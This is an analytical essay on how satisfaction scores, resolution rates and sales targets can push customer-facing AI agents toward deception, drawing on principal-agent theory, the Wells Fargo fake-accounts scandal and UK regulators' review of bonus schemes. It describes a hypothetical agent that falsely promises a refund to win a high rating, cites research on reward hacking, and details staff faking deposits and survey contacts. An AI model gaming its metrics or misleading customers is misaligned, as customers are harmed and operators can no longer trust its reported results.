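# Lessons from service-industry satisfaction metrics for deploying customer-facing AI agents

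## Service metrics and customer-facing AI agents

Service metrics are numbers companies use to judge how well their staff deal with customers, such as ratings, sales counts, call length and the share of problems staff settle without passing the customer on. Banks, shops and call centres have long tied pay and promotion to these metrics, and staff at some firms, notoriously the US bank Wells Fargo, misled customers to meet their targets. Companies now apply the same metrics to customer-facing AI agents, which are AI systems that talk to a company's customers and can act for it, for example by granting a refund or taking an order. The operator is the company that deploys the agent to its customers, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies it. A large operator may be its own vendor.

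Take an ordinary exchange. A customer bought a coat 45 days ago and wants the money back, but the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The agent could reply that the return period has ended, that it cannot refund the coat, and that a member of staff could consider an exception; the customer then asks for that member of staff. Or it could reply that the refund is on its way, although it has no power to issue one, and suggest a protection plan for next time, which the customer, now in a good mood, buys. Call these the plain reply and the pleasing reply. Their likely grades look like this:

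| Measure | Plain reply | Pleasing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score, a minute later | 2 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Sales target | no sale | one sale |
| Resolution rate | not resolved: a person took over | resolved |
| Honesty check against policy and records | pass | fail |

The customer will find out in a week or so, when no money arrives. By then the month's figures will already include the rating, the sale and the closed case. The grades may not always favor the false promise, since some customers respect a clear refusal, but nothing in the top three rows discourages the agent from making it.

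Real complaints follow the same pattern. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes a man who paid a deposit on a used car after an AI agent told him the price included transfer and registration fees. At the dealership, a salesperson asked him for another 1,000 yuan (about $148) for the transfer. Any sales count would have recorded the conversation as a success on the day he paid the deposit.

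### The measures and who supplies them

The customer satisfaction score (CSAT) is the rating a customer gives an interaction, usually just after it ends. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a short survey with a graded answer to a question such as whether the customer was satisfied with the help. The score therefore covers only customers who respond, and few of them can know at that point whether what they were told was true.

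The Net Promoter Score (NPS), which the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003, rests on a different question: how likely the customer is, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, people who answer 0 to 6 are detractors, and the rest drop out of the sum:

NPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

If 50 of 100 respondents are promoters and 20 are detractors, the Net Promoter Score (NPS) is +30. The formula discards much of the information in the ratings. A customer who moves from 6 to 7 raises the score as much as one who moves from 8 to 9, while a move from 0 to 6 does not raise it at all. NPS is popular largely because of a claimed link with growth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* cites research by the consultancy Bain, later a co-owner of the NPS trademark, in which a 12-point rise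 was associated with a doubling of a company's growth rate on average, with wide variation between industries. The finding concerns whole companies, so it lends little support to grading a single chat. Many operators nevertheless ask the NPS question right after a support conversation and call the result transactional NPS.

The resolution rate is the share of customer contacts that the operator counts as settled without a human taking over. The operator's own software records this when the conversation closes. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe a support agent they built at the technology company T-Tech. They count conversations closed without a human and track repeat contact separately, because "closure does not necessarily mean resolution". In a randomised test, their agent raised the closure figure from 63.3% to 80.8%. Repeat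 contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the gain was real, though the repeat contact rate was still high.

A resolution rate that counts every conversation closed without a human also counts customers who gave up. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll suggesting that giving up is not rare. More than half of the 1,001 US adults in the poll, which the vendor Parloa commissioned, said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. An operator can therefore raise its resolution rate by making it hard to reach a person. California has moved against this practice. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses there must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back.

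Handling time is the time a case takes from start to finish, which software also records. Reducing it can be purely beneficial. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that AI tools cut handling time by 64% at L'Oréal. Advisers there used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request. But a short conversation may be worse for a customer who does not understand a loan.

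A sales target, or quota, is the number of sales a worker or agent is expected to make in a given period. Management sets the target in advance, and a sale counts towards it when the customer signs or pays, before anyone knows whether the product suits the customer.

Improving one of these measures can also worsen another. Gupta and colleagues, who work at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, point out that a company can usually raise its agent's transactional NPS by letting resolution fall. If it sends the hard cases and the angry customers straight to staff, the agent's score rises even though the agent has not improved.

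### Two tasks, one of them measured

All of these numbers are proxy measures, easily counted stand-ins for what the company or the customer really wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of what happens when an employer pays for a proxy. In the simplest version, a worker has one task that can be measured, such as closing sales, and one that can't, such as explaining the terms honestly. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a reward *r* for each unit of the measured task.

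Suppose first that only total effort tires the worker, and that the worker is content to put in eight units a day without a bonus. At *r* = 0, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will split the day as the employer asks, perhaps four units each. If *r* is above zero, the worker can earn more without getting more tired by moving effort from explaining to selling, and so will stop explaining altogether. If the employer gets no value from the job without the unmeasured task of explaining, the bonus makes the job worthless to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom could therefore prove that a flat wage is best in such a case, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

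The collapse is sudden because the tasks are perfect substitutes. Usually they compete less sharply, and then effort drains away by degrees. Write *m* for measured and *u* for unmeasured effort, and let the worker's cost be ½(*m*−4)² + ½(*u*−4)² + ½(*m*−4)(*u*−4), where the last term makes each task harder the more the worker does of the other. The worker maximises *rm* minus this cost, which gives *m* = 4 + 4*r*/3 and *u* = 4 − 2*r*/3. Let the job's value to the employer be *m* × *u*, so that it needs both:

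| Reward rate *r* | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are only an illustration, but they show how a mild reward can help while a strong one ruins the job. The measured column keeps rising as the reward grows, so a manager who looks only at that column sees steady improvement. How strong a reward the employer can safely offer depends less than one might expect on how well it measures the rewarded task, and a good deal on how badly it measures the tasks that compete with it.

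Workers judged by a metric may manipulate it as well as neglect what it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing in favor of drilling. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to her pupils to improve her own rating. Their framework can treat such manipulation as another use of the worker's effort. The pleasing reply about the coat is another example, since the agent earned a good rating and closed the case without providing a refund.

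Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The multitask model is more useful for design because it shows that the damage grows with the strength of the reward, the competition between tasks, and the importance of what goes uncounted. AI researchers have taken up both ideas. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats choosing a reward for an AI system as closely related to the employer's problem.

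### What the agents do, and how many there are

At the end of 2026, some customer-facing agents can only look things up, while others can change a customer's account. T-Tech's agent answers questions about a referral programme using seven read-only tools. Nubank's card-delivery agent checks the courier's records, asks the customer about the address and can order a replacement card. Other Nubank agents work out instalment plans for overdue loans or explain credit limits, inside processes that staff oversee. In China, agents also quote costs and run promotions, which brings them close to sales work. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, Airbnb, Kakao and Alibaba among the companies with agents of this kind.

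AI agents are good at much of this work, though not yet as good as experienced staff. Gupta and colleagues found that transactional NPS for the card-delivery agent was 10 points below that of expert staff. The gap was about one point for card management and 23.6 points for debt. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examined 680,676 chats from August 2024 on Alibaba's Taobao platform, where an agent built on the models of the time resolved some standard chats alone. It found faster service and no material change in quality.

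Counts of deployment are less precise. The best official figures are American. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Census Bureau survey that received about 117,000 responses, though only about one firm in ten answered. It reports that about 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 52% did so in sales and marketing. That is roughly 9% of all firms, and much of this use must be copywriting rather than conversation. Agents are more common among large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from firms with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% from smaller firms. The uses they named most often were in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so the share with customer-facing agents is probably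 well below 40%.

Spending on AI in customer service is growing quickly, but few service leaders can show a financial return. The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 heads of customer service in the spring and found that their spending on AI had risen 38% while their overall budgets had risen 2%. Yet when Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 senior leaders from various industries, only 24% of those in customer service could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. A separate Gartner survey of 3,566 customers found that they used company chatbots no more than in 2022. In another survey by Gartner (2026), 91% of service leaders felt pressure from their executives to adopt AI. Managers under that pressure need a metric that shows improvement, and the resolution rate is the most readily available.

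### Four routes from a metric to an agent

The quickest way to give an agent a target is through its instructions, a text that the operator writes and the agent receives with every conversation. At Nubank, this text includes the agent's role, its limits and step-by-step routines that developers adapted from staff procedures. An operator can add a sentence such as "settle at least 80% of contacts without a handover" to the same text. The target takes effect with the next customer, and the operator can delete it just as quickly.

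During training, a program scores the agent's practice replies and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Stoianov and colleagues did this with 4,270 past support conversations. The core of their score was *p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*), where *p* is the share of the agent's factual claims that its own sources support and *c* reflects how many of the verified claims in the human's original answer the agent's reply covered. Developers can use customer ratings or sales as the score instead. Whichever they choose, the resulting behavior remains after training ends.

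A metric can also shape an agent's behavior without the agent ever being exposed to it, if the company uses the metric to choose between versions. Nubank tried ten variants of its card-delivery agent on live customers, starting each at 1% of traffic, and compared them on transactional NPS and resolution. For a later agent, Alcobaça and colleagues first screened revisions in simulated conversations, where a second AI model judged whether each handover to staff had been unnecessary. If one version closes more cases because it is slightly more evasive about the human option, this kind of comparison will tend to favor it, even if nobody intended that. Nubank also measures satisfaction, which offers some protection, and it found no statistically significant change in transactional NPS when a replacement model raised resolution by 8.82 percentage points.

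Which version of an agent performs better depends heavily on the metric. T-Tech trained one variant to imitate the content and manner of staff replies. Judged on how well it did this, the variant won 74.2% of decided comparisons against the version the company finally deployed. But it closed 78.6% of conversations with real customers, compared with 84.4% for the deployed version. In offline tests, a judge flagged 23.5% of the variant's answers for false or unsupported statements or broken rules, compared with 8.6% for the deployed version.

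The vendor's contract is the remaining route. *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution* (Knight, 2026) reports analysts' view that resolution is becoming the main measure by which buyers judge contact-centre AI. A contract can tie payment to this measure by paying the vendor for each resolved case. The multitask model then applies to the vendor almost unchanged, since the vendor is paid for one measured task but also has several unmeasured ones. The vendor may also control the other three routes.

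An AI agent earns no wage and has no job to lose, so the reward rate *r* has no direct counterpart for it, and we cannot assume that a bank clerk's reasons for cheating apply to it. Any comparison has to rest on the structure of the problem, in which behaviour is selected or strengthened according to a number that leaves out part of the job. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach, applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's result with the AI agent as the party that optimises. The model's account of why tasks compete needs replacing, however. A human worker's tasks compete because effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, which is the economists' definition as given in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026). An AI agent does not get tired, but its tasks compete within a reply because a single message cannot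 both promise the refund and truthfully say that there will be none.

T-Tech's experiments show that the distortion can appear even when no pay is involved. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded an agent only for covering the facts that staff had given, without penalizing unsupported additions, its replies addressed the customer's need in 86.8% of cases, but the judge flagged 76.7% of its written answers. When they rewarded only factual support, the judge flagged 24.8% of the written answers, but the agent addressed the customer's need in 61.8% of cases.

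## Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo, then the third-largest US bank by assets, dismissed about 5,300 employees for cheating on sales. They worked in the Community Bank, the division that ran its branches. Staff had opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for, and some had altered customers' records to hide it. Consultants identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised.

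The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's directors oversaw. Their law firm, Shearman & Sterling, held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were partly investigating themselves. According to a California Assembly document, the label "independent" covered every board member except the bank's president, and the four included the chair of the board's risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the report largely ignores the board's part in the scandal. This is a good reason to distrust what the directors wrote about the board, but a weaker reason to distrust their findings on sales targets, which rest on the bank's data and emails. A federal regulator later reached the same findings. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community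 Bank, declined an interview, so her side comes only from documents and colleagues.

### How the targets worked

Wells Fargo's strategy was cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Tayan explains in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* that customers with several products were significantly more profitable, and that the bank knew more about them when it made credit decisions. The bank wanted eight products per household and counted about six in late 2013.

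The Community Bank set each year's target by adding growth to the previous year's sales. When a manager proposed 4% growth in 2002, Tolstedt asked for 10% to 15%. The exchange appears in the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, issued in January 2020 against Tolstedt and four other former executives. According to the OCC, the targets rose every year from 2002 until 2013. The planners spoke of "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to reach their targets.

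Regional managers complained that the previous year's sales included many accounts nobody used, so growth had to start from an inflated base. Suppose a branch sold 100 products last year, 10 of them unwanted. Its target rises by 10% a year, while real demand grows by 3%. This year the target is 110 and customers want about 93 products, a gap of 17. Next year the target is 121 and the gap is about 26. If the branch fills the gap with unwanted accounts, it hits its target, and the planners conclude that the target was realistic.

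Headquarters passed the annual plan down to regions, branches and individual bankers, and managers tracked progress daily. Tayan reports that when a branch missed its daily target, the shortfall was added to the next day's target. Daily and monthly "Motivator" reports ranked managers by sales down to district level, and some managers "lived and died by" them. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report a sales figure. In Arizona, the regional head Pam Conboy had her managers hold several calls a day about sales. Her region rose from last to first in the rankings within two years, and Tolstedt presented her as a model.

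The pressure peaked at the start of each year. In 2003 the Community Bank launched a campaign called "Jump into January", with higher daily targets and extra rewards. The OCC found that the target for the month could reach 12% of the yearly total, compared with about 8% under an even split. Managers encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives as prospects. Bankers also held back accounts that customers had requested in December and opened them in January, a practice known as sandbagging. Senior regional managers criticised the campaign, but one witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending it would hurt the whole year's sales. In 2013 the bank replaced it with Accelerate, which some staff regarded as the same campaign under a new name.

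To qualify for any bonus, a branch banker had to meet minimum thresholds, typically including products sold per day and daily profit. Bankers who exceeded the thresholds could reach bronze, silver or gold tiers. In the first quarter of 2012, about 9 qualifying sales a day could earn a banker $250 for the quarter, about 11 could earn $500, and 13 could earn $800. Bankers could earn further rewards for profit and customer experience. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to the sales targets, so a banker who missed them risked a poor review as well as losing the bonus.

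As early as 2004, Tolstedt wrote in an email to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank rewarding its bankers only for sales per day was "asking for trouble".

### What the bank's figures show

FTI Consulting, a data analysis firm hired by the directors' lawyers, traced several measures over the following years. The bank measured sales quality by the Rolling Funding Rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. When an account stays empty, the customer often didn't want it.

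| Measure | Early figure | Worst figure | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct, per quarter | 288 (second quarter of 2007) | 1,469 (fourth quarter of 2013) | 958 (first quarter) |
| Dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct, per quarter | 61 (second quarter of 2007) | 447 (fourth quarter of 2013) | 162 (first quarter) |
| Share of new accounts funded | about 90% (2005) | below 80% (2012) | above 95% |

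The raw count of allegations overstates the rise, because Wells Fargo had taken over another large bank, Wachovia, and had many more staff by 2013. The total rose fivefold, while allegations per employee nearly tripled. Some allegations also concerned offences that cost customers nothing, such as claiming credit for a colleague's referral. When FTI left those out, the rate per employee doubled between 2008 and 2013. The largest category, at 39% of allegations, was selling a product without the customer's knowledge or consent.

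The number of allegations also depends on how hard a company looks. Wells Fargo began to search its data for suspicious patterns only around 2012, and allegations peaked in the quarter when the Los Angeles Times first reported on the cheating. The bank then suspended the searches from December 2013 until about July 2014. Its directors wrote that it did so to look for the root cause, while the OCC alleged that it wanted to limit dismissals. Either way, part of the fall in dismissals after 2013 may reflect less searching.

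The funding rate doesn't have this weakness, since it began to fall years before the searches started. In every year from 2008, the rate was also lower for accounts opened in January than the monthly average. The bankers and the products were largely the same as in other months, but the targets were higher. Some of the dip could be seasonal, for example if customers have less money to deposit after Christmas. The January comparison is still the closest thing in the record to an experiment on the targets, and it fits what staff told the investigators about the campaign.

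### Simulated funding

The Community Bank began tracking funding rates in the early 2000s, after an increase in sales cheating, and gradually attached consequences to them. In 2010, district managers had to reach a rate of 85% or risk a cut in their bonuses. By the end of 2013, the rate also counted in ordinary bankers' bonus plans. Such a rule is a quality gate, a minimum standard that employees must meet before their sales earn any reward.

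Bankers could get sales credit for empty accounts by making them look funded. According to investigation notes, the bank at one point required a $100 deposit in a new account before it credited the banker with the sale. A banker could move $100 from the customer's existing account into the new one and then move it back, and the bank's system would count the new account as funded. Some bankers deposited and withdrew their own money instead. The bank called this simulated funding. When its analysts finally searched for it in 2013, they looked for accounts that had received a single transfer, sent the money back within a day and had no activity after that.

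PwC, a consultancy, searched accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 and flagged the 1.5 million deposit accounts mentioned earlier as possibly unauthorised. It could not be sure from the search alone, since a customer may have good reasons to move money in and out. The number of flagged accounts peaked in the first quarter of 2012, and California and Arizona had the most. PwC later reviewed a longer period, 2009 to 2016, and counted about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts.

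The gate therefore made some of the misconduct worse. A banker who opened an unwanted account and left it empty wasted the bank's money and misused the customer's details, but one who faked the deposit also moved the customer's money without permission. House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) puts the penalties and overdraft fees that customers incurred on these deposit accounts at about $2 million.

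Managers could also meet the funding requirement without fraud by treating the minimum as the target. Conboy told one district manager that the manager's team should work within the 87.5% guideline, which allowed one new account in eight to stay empty. "You and I have discussed the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts," she wrote. Her reasoning was sound by the bank's measures, because a branch whose accounts were all funded was probably turning down sales that would have counted, and the bank did not reward the extra quality.

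Staff tampered with the customer survey too. Some bankers entered false phone numbers or replaced customers' email addresses with their own so that the bank could not reach people who might give less than a perfect score. One branch manager falsified phone numbers and told her employees to do the same, which led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' numbers.

All these checks relied on records that the people being checked could edit. Some customer-facing AI agents can also edit such records. If an agent can change contact details or mark a case as confirmed by the customer, its operator should not use those fields to judge it.

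The gaming does not account for the improvement after 2013, however. Suspected cases of simulated funding fell steadily from the third quarter of 2013 until the review period ended in July 2015, while the funding rate continued to rise. If faked deposits had caused the rise, suspected cases should have increased too, unless the fakes had become harder to spot.

### Pressure and pay

To test whether the bankers cheated for bonuses, Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 of the bank's investigation records on employees who had been caught and had left. Most of the dismissed employees had admitted the misconduct. They often blamed sales pressure but infrequently mentioned bonuses. The directors concluded that pressure was the main motive, though they added that the bonus plans contributed by giving sales too much weight.

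This evidence is flawed because the lawyers did not draw a random sample and deliberately included a large share of managers. The directors also acknowledged that the explanation may be self-serving, since fear is a more sympathetic motive than money. But other evidence also suggests that employees cheated out of fear. In 2004 the bank's internal investigators wrote that the incentive to cheat came from fear of losing one's job. The OCC alleged that from 2011 to the third quarter of 2016 the bank dismissed about 8,520 people over their sales performance, which includes missed targets. That is more than it dismissed for cheating over nearly the same period. The bank's head of investigations testified that a manager was almost certain to know when a banker missed a target, whereas a banker who issued an unauthorised product was very unlikely to be caught.

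The bonus tiers also gave bankers a fairly weak incentive to make each additional sale. If the figures for early 2012 are daily averages over a quarter of about 63 working days, a banker who went from 9 sales a day to 11 had to make about 126 more sales for an extra $250. That is roughly $2 a sale, too little for most people to forge a signature. Total bonuses were not trivial, though. Tayan puts them at up to 15–20% of salary for personal bankers and 3% for tellers. Pay also mattered higher up, because sales counted for a third of the bonus requirements for district managers, who passed the pressure on to the branches. A teller who cheated out of fear of a manager may have been responding indirectly to the manager's bonus.

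An operator can recreate much of what the bankers described with an AI agent by giving it a number to reach, constantly comparing it with others, and removing it if it falls short. Expecting the agent to be safe because it earns nothing might be reasonable if bonuses had caused the cheating.

Managers rarely had to ask for misconduct. One branch employee said that when the manager remarked late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts, everyone knew what that meant. A district manager told a new recruit to do "whatever it took to meet numbers unless it was downright unethical". An operator might easily give an agent a similar instruction, with a firm target and a vague exception, and leave the agent to work out what the exception covers.

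AI agents may have nothing like fear, but removing low scorers can spread cheating even if fear changes nobody's behaviour. In a hypothetical group of 100 bankers, 20 cheat. Each year, 60% of the honest bankers miss their targets and leave, but only 10% of the cheats do. After the first year, 32 honest bankers and 18 cheats remain. The bank hires 50 replacements, 20% of whom cheat, which brings the number of cheats to 28. A year later there are about 34. If nothing else changes, the number levels off at 60, even though no individual has become less honest.

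These numbers are invented, but the bank had the conditions for this kind of selection. Staff turnover in the Community Bank was at least 30% in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015. Managers frequently promoted people for high sales, and those people then taught others. One East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account. An operator that keeps the best-selling version of its agent is selecting in the same way, but it can do so in weeks and deploy that version to every customer at once.

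### Why the leaders were reassured

Survey results seemed to show Stumpf and his colleagues that the bank was healthy. When Wells Fargo (2017) announced the directors' findings, it named positive customer and employee surveys among the reasons Stumpf had been too slow to question the sales practices. The bank's employee engagement scores ranked in the top fifth of US companies.

Customers could be satisfied because they didn't know about the unauthorized accounts. The bank generally closed an unfunded account automatically within 60 to 90 days, and only 1.7% of the unfunded accounts that FTI examined had incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. Most of these customers would have had little reason to notice the accounts or to give their banker a low rating. Staff had also removed some likely critics from the survey. There were warnings beyond the overall score. According to the House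 Financial Services Committee Republicans, surveys in 2009 had already shown that customers resented the constant requests to buy more.

The bank's headline sales figure, which executives and investors watched, did not reveal the cheating either. FTI recalculated the number of products per household without the unfunded accounts, the suspected simulated funding and the potentially unauthorised credit cards. This lowered the figure, which was about six, by no more than 0.04 in any quarter, even though such cheating could save a banker's job.

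The dismissal rate also reassured executives. By late 2013 Stumpf knew that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 Community Bank employees, roughly 1%, each year for sales misconduct. He concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the sales targets, found it "mind boggling" that the number was so low and took it as a sign that the bank's employees were more ethical than the general population.

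The mistake was to treat the share of employees caught as the share who cheated. The two are related as follows:

share who cheat = share dismissed ÷ chance that a cheat is caught and dismissed

A dismissal rate of 1% a year means that 2% of employees cheat if the bank catches half of all cheats in a year, and 20% if it catches one in twenty. The directors added that dismissals accumulate, so the bank removed more than 1% of its people over several years. This mattered far less than the chance of being caught, which the leaders did not know. Assuming a workforce of about 100,000 and turnover of 35% a year, roughly 275,000 people would have worked in the division over five years, and 5,300 dismissals would be about 2% of them.

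An employee who simulated funding probably had a very low chance of being investigated. The OCC alleged that in 2014 about 30,000 employees a month showed activity that suggested simulated funding, and that the bank referred only the most extreme 0.01% for investigation, or about three people a month. In 2015 it relaxed the cut-off to 0.05%, or 15 to 18 people a month. Many of the 30,000 may have been innocent. But a cut-off of this kind fixes in advance what share of suspects the bank will investigate, so the number of people caught is almost useless for estimating how common the offence is.

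The bank's security staff found better evidence almost by accident. They had set up a few undercover accounts for fictitious customers to help law enforcement. Within 24 hours, two employees had ordered debit cards for these customers and recorded having spoken to them.

Stumpf also misread the nature of the offences. In May 2015 he wrote to a colleague that about two-thirds of the people dismissed had only gamed the bank's monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. He meant this to be reassuring, but if he was right, most of the known offenders had been interfering with the checks he relied on.

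The bank's auditors made a related error. In December 2013 they rated the system for detecting sales misconduct "Effective" because it found offenders and the bank dismissed them. A year earlier they had judged that the bonus plans adequately balanced sales against customer service and sales quality. They based that judgment mainly on the plan documents and did not interview any bankers about how the plans worked in practice.

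An operator that reviews its agent's conversations can make the same mistake. If reviewers find fault with 1% of transcripts, the true rate may be far higher, because a false statement about a refund often looks fine to someone who doesn't check the account. The operator also has no close equivalent to dismissing an employee, since deleting a bad conversation from the record leaves the same agent talking to the next customer.

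### Were individuals to blame?

In May 2015 Tolstedt's team told the board's risk committee that the root cause was intentional misconduct by employees and that the targets were not responsible. Some evidence supported this view. The employee handbook prohibited the practices, the bank provided ethics training and a hotline, and many employees worked under the same targets without being caught. Employees accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct in only nine of the 1,341 records. Local management also made a difference. The funding rate in Los Angeles was below the Community Bank average until 2009 and consistently above it afterwards, even when FTI excluded suspected simulated funding.

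The directors replied that the bank had confused effect with cause. Their main evidence was timing. Misconduct rose and quality fell as the targets became harder, and both trends reversed after the bank began to ease the targets in 2013. The timing alone is not conclusive, because press coverage and closer monitoring began at about the same time.

The bank's earlier history strengthens the directors' case. Sales cheating cases rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. In 2002, investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had taken part in one scheme. The bank responded with training, detection and dismissals, but the problem grew for another decade under largely new staff, which a few dishonest recruits can hardly explain. In their 2004 report, the internal investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets and stop threatening to dismiss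 people who missed them. They pointed to two other banks that had revised their sales incentives and then dismissed far fewer people for cheating.

The bankers who forged signatures did wrong, but the system they worked in was also bad. People differ in how much pressure they will bear before they cheat, so a higher target leads more of them to cheat. Dismissing the bankers did not reduce the pressure on their replacements.

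It is unclear how many employees were involved. In its 2020 charges, the OCC alleged that hundreds of thousands had taken part over 14 years, a figure that rests partly on extrapolation from the monitoring data. In its decisions against three of the former executives, the OCC (2025) wrote "thousands of employees". The penalties in those cases were later reduced. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, two of the executives settled for a total of $150,000 after orders to pay $8.5 million, and the third paid nothing. The OCC told Banking Dive that all its actions had been warranted. The settlements concern the liability of particular executives and do not change the evidence about the targets. Stumpf agreed in testimony to the OCC that the problem had been systemic.

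The Community Bank kept the targets for so long because its leaders believed they worked. Even the OCC accepted that the pressure produced more legitimate sales than the bank would otherwise have made. Raphaelson considered it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. His team called the unwanted accounts "slippage", and one member worried that strict enforcement would lead bankers to attempt fewer sales. Regional managers repeatedly asked the bank to stop counting second checking accounts, which were easy to sell to people who did not need them, but Tolstedt did not agree to a trial until 2016. The bank reduced the targets for 2013 and 2014, but they were still too high to meet.

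On 8 September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city of Los Angeles. The board first learned from the settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people. Five days later the bank announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches from January 2017, when a pay plan based on customer service was to begin. At the board's urging, it brought the date forward to 1 October 2016.

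## Thresholds, accelerators and commission

The pressure a bonus creates to mislead customers depends on its structure as well as its size. In early 2012, a Wells Fargo banker who climbed from one bonus tier to the next earned, on average, about $2 for each extra sale. But the bonus rose in steps, so a banker who finished the quarter one sale short of the $500 tier received $250, and one more sale would have added another $250.

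The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's financial regulator until 2013, described the common incentive structures in its guidance to firms, *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013). Under a threshold, staff earn a bonus only on sales above a minimum number. An accelerator pays a higher rate on sales beyond a target. A retrospective accelerator pays the higher rate on every sale in the period once the seller passes the target, including those already made.

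### What the fiftieth sale is worth

Suppose a firm pays £10 a sale, and the rate rises to £20 on every sale once the seller makes the 50th. A seller with 49 sales earns 49 × £10 = £490. A seller with 50 earns 50 × £20 = £1,000, so the 50th sale is worth £510. Other shapes built from similar rates give very different results:

| Reward | Pay for 49 sales | Pay for 50 sales | Worth of the 50th sale |
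|---|---|---|---|
| Flat £10 | £490 | £500 | £10 |
| Flat £20 | £980 | £1,000 | £20 |
| Flat £10, capped at £400 | £400 | £400 | £0 |
| Threshold: £20 a sale from the 50th on | £0 | £20 | £20 |
| Accelerator: £10, then £20 from the 50th on | £490 | £510 | £20 |
| Retrospective accelerator | £490 | £1,000 | £510 |

The flat £20 commission and the retrospective accelerator both cost the firm £1,000 for 50 sales. But a seller with 49 sales who tells the next customer that the product is wrong for them gives up £20 under the flat rate and £510 under the accelerator.

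On the last afternoon of the month, a seller with 49 sales has £510 at stake, while one with 20 has no realistic chance of reaching the target. Earlier in the month, nobody knows which sale will be decisive. Mis-selling caused by a step should therefore cluster just below the target and near the end of the period, so firms can look for it there. The FSA criticised one firm whose data did not show changes in a seller's pattern around a target. It also thought it very unlikely that any firm could control the risks of a retrospective accelerator.

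An ordinary accelerator has no such cliff, but it gives staff who have passed the target a reason to push for more sales before the count resets. A threshold has the same effect, and the pressure is greater if the firm adds last month's shortfall to this month's minimum. A cap stops the reward above a certain point, and the FSA listed caps among the features that might reduce risk, but a seller who has reached the cap has a reason to hold finished sales back until next month. A flat rate has no steps, but it pays as much for an unsuitable sale as for a suitable one, and a flat £100 a sale would probably tempt more people to make unsuitable sales than an accelerator that rises from £10 to £20.

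The FSA listed commission-only pay, where the seller has no basic salary, among the features that significantly raise the risk of mis-selling, because staff need a minimum number of sales each month to pay their bills. That minimum acts as a threshold even when the commission rate is flat. A small vendor that depends on fees per sale could face the same pressure.

A step can affect an AI agent directly only if the agent has access to its sales count. An agent that handles one conversation at a time, with no running total, has no way to tell that it is on its 49th sale. If the operator adds the month's count to its instructions, it has the same information as the seller on the last afternoon. Even without the count, the step may affect the people who adjust the agent's instructions, or a vendor whose contract pays a higher fee beyond a certain volume.

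### How British firms paid their sellers

Between September 2010 and September 2011 the FSA reviewed 22 firms, including high-street banks, insurers and investment firms. It looked only at in-house sales teams and left out firms with fewer than 20 sales staff. Twenty of the 22 had pay features that raised the risk of mis-selling, and in six of them the risk was significant. Eleven of the 20 were not properly addressing the risk, and another five had some shortcomings in their controls. The FSA reported no such problem at the other four.

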